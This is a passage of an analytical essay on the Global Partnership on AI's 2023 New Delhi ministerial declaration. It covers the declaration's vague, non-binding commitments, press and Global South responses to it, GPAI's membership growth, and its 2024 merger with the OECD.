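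Defenders of GPAI can point to some progress since the OECD page was written, when there were 25 members. Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye had joined by December 2023, raising the number of middle-income members from three to seven. In paragraph 4 the ministers credited Japan's year as chair with making GPAI more diverse and inclusive. On the day they adopted the declaration, Senegal also gained a seat on the steering committee, and with it a say in GPAI's work plans. That gives Senegal more practical influence than another sentence in a communiqué would, but it is one seat for a continent of over fifty states.

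There is also a case for a club. Governments share data and computing more readily with partners whose laws they trust, and paragraph 7 makes any sharing subject to intellectual property and data protection rules. A club can also work on the problems of countries outside it. Slovenia took this position in New Delhi. According to GOV.SI's *Slovenia at Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit in India* (2023), its representative welcomed the declaration and described GPAI as a body of "like-minded partners", but called for more projects on the Global South's challenges and on the digital divide with countries that lack basic infrastructure.

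This defence is weakened by the fact that small groups can usually agree on more. Twenty-nine like-minded governments could have named a project or committed money to one, but they did neither. India also does not fully control enlargement, because the current rules, as set out by the OECD, require the consensus of the full membership to admit a new country. By April 2026 there were 46 members, and Senegal was still the only African one listed in *What is GPAI?*, published by NICT, the Japanese research institute that hosts GPAI's Tokyo centre.

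### Responses from the South itself

The warmest response to India's role came from Suchith Anand, who posted on the Research Data Alliance forum in a personal capacity. Anand argued that access to AI research and resources is concentrated in the West, which could deepen existing inequalities even though AI has the power to reduce them. Anand thought India could bridge North and South with the help of GPAI's "diverse membership", and cited India's successful campaign to make the African Union a permanent member of the G20 as evidence of its good faith.

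The G20 example is a good one, but GPAI compares poorly with it. India gave a whole continent a place at the G20 by bringing in the African Union, but secured nothing comparable in GPAI three months later. Anand's hopes for the following years also rested largely on the G20, which Brazil and then South Africa were about to chair.

Africans took part in the summit outside the ministers' meeting. Neema Lugangira, a Tanzanian member of parliament who chaired the African Parliamentary Network on Internet Governance, gave a keynote on the global AI divide on the last day. According to the Indian government's summary, participants in the session acknowledged disparities between regions and called for skilled researchers and better infrastructure. Tanzania was not a member of GPAI, and the ministers had adopted the declaration the day before her speech.

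No Senegalese comment on the declaration has been found. In SenePlus' *L’IA, modèle de cohésion*, Christine Fages, the French ambassador to Senegal, cited Senegal's position as GPAI's only African member as a sign of its leadership in AI while promoting the AI summit in Paris.

The closest Latin American response came from Brazil, and it concerned GPAI in general. According to O Mundo Diplomático's *ministra da tecnologia se encontra com embaixadir da servia* (2024), Luciana Santos, Brazil's science minister, told the Serbian ambassador in August 2024 that the projects of GPAI's working groups were in line with Brazil's priorities. The ambassador had come to invite her to a GPAI meeting in Belgrade, so some politeness was to be expected. Still, she praised the experts' projects, which had been running since 2020, and did not mention anything ministers had declared in New Delhi.

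## Did a non-binding text lead to anything?

It is hard to find anything that happened because of the 2023 declaration, partly because the ministers promised so little that anyone could check.

In the declaration, the ministers "acknowledge" something five times, "support" and "reaffirm" three things each, and "embrace" one. They never use "shall" or "will". Their only "must" is in paragraph 6, where equitable access to resources "must be considered, accounted for, or addressed". Considering it would be enough to meet this requirement, and the ministers do not specify who should do so. No government has to report on its progress, and the ministers set no date for a review.

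Paragraph 5 comes closest to a testable promise. In it, the ministers commit to "undertaking the adoption of relevant projects", which presumably means that governments would use GPAI's work. But they would do so "in line with country-specific contexts and priorities", so a government that adopted nothing could say that no project had suited it.

### What the editorials made of it

The ministers did not ban any AI systems in the declaration, but Business Standard had expected something much firmer. Its editorial of 12 December, the day the summit opened, described the European Union's AI Act, which bans some systems, such as those that score people on their behaviour. The newspaper considered the Act a reasonable basis for global regulation and predicted that GPAI would "probably look at adopting some version of this".

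After the summit, an editorial in The Tribune, a Chandigarh daily, nevertheless listed "creating an international framework on AI trust and safety" among the declaration's achievements. An editorial in Telangana Today, from Hyderabad, was a little more careful and said that countries had agreed to use GPAI to create such a framework. Neither description fits the text any better than the press agency's similar claim.

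The mistake very probably came from the minister's briefing. Outlook India had quoted Chandrasekhar's "front and centre" line. The Tribune repeated it without quotation marks, and Telangana Today changed the phrase to "forefront". The Tribune and Telangana Today both repeated the claim about healthcare. They also share several almost identical sentences, including one about India's wish to promote its digital public infrastructure abroad, so they should count as one opinion at most.

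Both newspapers argued that strict rules in one country achieve little when the offender, the victim and the crime are in different jurisdictions. The Tribune attributed the argument to Chandrasekhar, while Telangana Today presented it as its own view. It is a good argument for international rules, but it counts against the declaration they were praising, because in paragraph 3 the ministers promised only to continue working "within our respective jurisdictions".

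The *Indian Express* was more sceptical in its editorial of 19 December, which the blogger rahuluach (2023) reposted as *Express View on AI summit in Delhi*. The newspaper thought that Modi had set out a balanced approach at the summit, but that carrying it out would test "the cumbersome ways of India's administrative state". It said that India lacked computing power and needed many more AI engineers, and that its government had an "entrenched habit of hoarding data". It also thought that India would preside over GPAI without having decided how it wanted the world to govern AI. As evidence, it cited India's reluctance to sign several recent declarations on civilian and military AI, but did not name them.

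That last point is questionable, since India had signed the Bletchley Declaration only weeks earlier. The editorial is about the summit and India's ambitions, and does not mention the New Delhi declaration. Even so, its doubts about India's capacity to deliver are more useful than the praise in the other two newspapers, because they can be compared with what happened next.

India has since made progress on computing and data at home. Lele and Pradhan (2026), in *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, report that the government's IndiaAI programme offers start-ups about 34,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems, at subsidised rates. A public platform called AIKosh provides more than 1,000 datasets and 208 models for free. These are results of a national programme that Modi was already planning when he opened the GPAI summit. They do not show whether GPAI's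 members shared resources with one another.

### Would binding rules have been better?

In a paper for MP-IDSA, an Indian defence institute, Lele and Pradhan call GPAI an essential framework. However, they criticise it for excluding China, which reduces the reach of any norms it develops, and for having "no accountability mechanisms for project execution". They add that its narrow membership limits meaningful governance. They are judging GPAI as a body and do not mention the 2023 declaration. They also date GPAI's launch to 2018, two years too early.

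Their point about accountability nevertheless applies to paragraph 5, in which the ministers promised to adopt projects without saying who would check whether they did. The paper also cites earlier research, which found that only a quarter of the countries that signed up to UNESCO's non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of AI had devised and implemented the recommended policy tools.

Lele and Pradhan argue that strict, binding rules would restrict innovation in the Global South while leaving rich countries' technological advantages intact. They also warn that governments could use vague ideas of "safe" or "responsible" AI as an excuse to deny technology to poorer countries. Instead of a treaty, they prefer voluntary frameworks with measurable outcomes and deadlines, in which some commitments would be obligatory "to a limited extent". By that standard, the 2023 declaration is weak more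 because it is vague than because it is non-binding.

Voluntary texts can have influence. The OECD's 2019 Recommendation is also non-binding, yet the OECD notes that it provided the basis for the AI principles G20 leaders endorsed that June. The 2023 declaration has had a smaller influence of the same kind. Chaudhuri quoted its lines on access to resources in the 2024 debate over whether India should have an AI safety institute. Some experts and officials in that debate thought such an institute could be a bridge between North and South.

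Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment defends the AI safety summits in similar terms. On a Carnegie podcast, he answered the complaint that nobody enforces their declarations by citing the eradication of smallpox, cuts in nuclear weapons and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. He thinks such progress looks messy and incremental from the inside. But these examples offer little support for the 2023 declaration, because the Montreal Protocol is a treaty with timetables, much of the reduction in nuclear weapons also rested on treaties, and the smallpox campaign had staff and money.

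A better defence is that nothing stronger was available. In July 2024, GPAI ministers reaffirmed their commitment to UNESCO's Recommendation. When a delegation suggested mentioning it again in Belgrade that December, after GPAI had grown, the chair replied that members were "not fully aligned" on the idea. The meeting record (GPAI, 2025) also shows that one delegation needed more time for internal approval of the text, and that another submitted a note on how it understood the word "gender". Governments that could not agree to cite UNESCO's voluntary principles were unlikely to sign a treaty on AI.

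The declaration's non-binding status explains the lack of legal duties but not the lack of follow-up. Outsiders can monitor a voluntary text if its promises are specific enough. The University of Toronto's G20 Research Group monitored the AI commitment in the G20's 2023 New Delhi declaration in its *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024). Nobody appears to have done the same for the GPAI declaration.

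### Five promises and what became of them

Three later texts allow a rough check: GPAI's July 2024 declaration, the Belgrade declaration that GPAI (2024) ministers agreed that December, and a statement the co-chairs of the GPAI (2026) Council issued after its February 2026 meeting in New Delhi. The first column gives paragraph numbers from the 2023 declaration.

| Promise | July 2024 | Belgrade, December 2024 | Co-chairs, February 2026 |
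|---|---|---|---|
| Access to computing and data (7) | Digital divides, but nothing on shared computing | Gaps in infrastructure and data, as a topic for analysis | Live data on computing capacity |
| Agriculture (9) | Not mentioned | One of many topics for analysis | A project on AI's impact on agriculture and other sectors |
| Poorer members (14) | Reaffirmed | Developing and emerging economies welcome | Malta and Saudi Arabia join |
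| Adoption of GPAI projects (5, 11) | Not mentioned | Support for publicising GPAI's work | No government named as having adopted one |
| "Independent and unique identity" (13) | Recalled, alongside a partnership with the OECD | GPAI confirmed as the official name | Partnership described as a success |

**Computing and data.** According to the OECD's *Report on GPAI Sustainable Agriculture Convening* (2025), India proposed two themes at the 2023 summit, sustainable agriculture and "Collaborative AI for Global Partnership", and GPAI included both on its agenda. None of the three later texts mentions a project through which members share computing power. The live data that the co-chairs welcomed would be useful for showing where capacity is, but would not give anyone access to it.

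GPAI's members had ample computing power to share. Lele and Pradhan cite an estimate that the United States has 75 per cent of the world's computing capacity and Britain another 5 per cent, and both are members. Yet in January 2026 Lele and Pradhan were still urging India to promote a shared pool of computing for researchers in the Global South, and they found the plans for wider access to AI resources "vague". Paragraph 7 of the declaration had endorsed much the same idea two years earlier, so this is fairly strong evidence that little had come of it.

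The promise on agriculture was better kept, mainly because it required less. The ministers had embraced farming as a "thematic priority", and GPAI held a meeting on it. But the theme was less new than the ministers suggested. The OECD's *Broad Adoption of AI by SMEs in the Agriculture and Farming Sector* (2025) covers work GPAI was already doing in 2023. A fuller report on the project describes a web portal of AI uses in crop and animal farming, meant to encourage independent farmers and co-operatives to try the technology.

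It is unclear what farmers gained from any of this. After the February 2026 summit, an OECD article on food and farming suggested that GPAI "could take next steps" and examine where AI was delivering results. The proposal is sensible, but this work still had to be done more than two years after the declaration.

Paragraph 14 of the Declaration aimed to bring in poorer members, but GPAI has since grown mostly by adding richer countries. The July 2024 partnership with the OECD brought in the sixteen OECD countries that were not yet members. Only two of these, Colombia and Costa Rica, were middle-income by the World Bank's 2023–24 classification. The number of low- and middle-income members therefore rose from seven to nine, but their share fell from a quarter to about a fifth. Malta and Saudi Arabia, both high-income, joined in February 2026. The co-chairs presented their arrival as a sign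 of momentum, which it may be, but it does not advance that aim.

The most practical help for poorer countries was a lower fee. Members had been paying €54,000 a year towards GPAI's secretariat. In a June 2024 concept note, GPAI (2024) proposed an initial €20,000 for members that do not already contribute to the OECD's core budget. But no low-income country had joined by February 2026.

There is least to report on the adoption of projects. The co-chairs wrote that GPAI had built "important bridges between research and AI policy development", and listed databases, analysis and policy tools. They gave no example of a government that had adopted an expert project. Their two-page statement may have left some out, but GPAI had promised to promote adoption and had good reason to publicise any success.

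The new arrangements may also have made adoption harder. Under the concept note, experts can still run projects outside the official programme of work, but the partnership's budget does not pay for them. These projects carry a separate "affiliated" brand, which they may use only after members have had three weeks to comment.

### Did GPAI keep its independence?

The fifth promise is the most awkward, because within seven months of making it GPAI agreed to join forces with the OECD. The concept note shows that GPAI's future was already in doubt when the ministers met in December 2023. The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end that month. Members had tried and failed to negotiate a replacement during 2023, so they supported a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024. At the New Delhi summit, ministers welcomed a proposal for a small working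 group on GPAI's future structure.

The New Delhi Declaration mentions none of this. Its pledge in paragraph 13 to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity" seems to be an opening position in an unfinished negotiation, or perhaps an assurance to members who feared absorption by the OECD, though someone reading only the declaration would take it for a statement of confidence.

The working group began with 18 members and met five times between January and May 2024. It may be the task force that Jain had heard about in December, but it discussed GPAI's governance, not rules for AI. In July, the ministers did not mention any group that had met to draft such rules.

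On 7 March, twelve weeks after the declaration, GPAI's Executive Council chose to create a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The alternative was to keep GPAI's own governance structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD. Ministers then approved the details by written procedure, with silence counting as consent. The deadline was 28 June, two days before the hosting agreement ran out.

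Critics could reasonably call this a retreat. GPAI turned down the option of a separate secretariat. The partnership works under OECD rules of procedure and relies mainly on the OECD's budget. It started with 44 countries, 38 of them OECD members. Slovenia, a member of both bodies, wrote in *GPAI and OECD promote international efforts for trustworthy AI* (GOV.SI, 2024) that GPAI "has merged with" the OECD. The OECD went further in a 2026 article on farming, calling GPAI "the OECD's".

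The wording of the July declaration also suggests a retreat. In point 6 the ministers recognise the 2023 text, in which they "stated" their dedication to an independent identity, but they do not renew that pledge. They do "reaffirm" their commitment to a diverse membership. They announce the partnership in point 9.

The July text also dropped both of India's themes, even though India was the chair. The ministers gave more space to safety than in 2023, adding malicious use, discrimination, children's wellbeing and environmental damage to their list of risks, but they attached no new measures to the list. The missing themes may not mean much, since most of the July declaration concerns how the new partnership would work, and both themes returned in some form in Belgrade.

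The first argument for the partnership is the expiry date, since without a deal GPAI would have needed a new host, staff and funding within months. The OECD (2024) argued that the two bodies would extend their "collective reach" by combining their expertise. According to the concept note, the partnership would also lower costs and reduce duplicated work. GPAI had also never been fully independent of its host.

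Non-OECD countries also benefited. Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore take part "on equal footing", and because members decide by consensus, any of them can block a decision. Under the concept note, the centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo kept seats on the steering group, and citizens of all member countries were to become eligible for jobs in the secretariat. In Belgrade, ministers confirmed that GPAI would remain the official name "to remove any ongoing uncertainty", which suggests that some members were still uneasy about it.

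GPAI was still meeting and admitting members in 2026, so the 2024 deal has served its basic purpose. The co-chairs' praise for the deal adds little evidence, because they were describing their own organisation. But GPAI's survival does not show that ministers kept their 2023 promise. They preserved its name and its experts but gave up much of its administrative independence.

The new body has not kept up its earlier pace of declarations. Slovakia planned to host a GPAI summit on 25–26 November 2025 and to have ministers adopt a "Bratislava Declaration", according to a note published by the Council of the EU. In mid-2026, the Belgrade declaration was still the last on the OECD's list of GPAI declarations. The co-chairs' statement from New Delhi in February 2026 summarises a meeting, and ministers did not adopt it as a declaration.

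### The 2023 summit in the coverage of 2026

With the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, India became the first developing country to host a summit in the series that began at Bletchley. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle called it the first developing country to host a global AI summit, but India had already hosted GPAI ministers from several continents in December 2023 and July 2024. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) more precisely calls the event "the first in this series to be hosted by a Global South nation".

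Specialists also overlooked the earlier meeting. Lele and Pradhan discuss GPAI and describe India's part in the Bletchley and Paris summits, but do not mention that India had chaired GPAI or hosted its ministers. Even GPAI's co-chairs, writing in New Delhi, referred to the July 2024 and Belgrade declarations but not to the one ministers had adopted in New Delhi in 2023.
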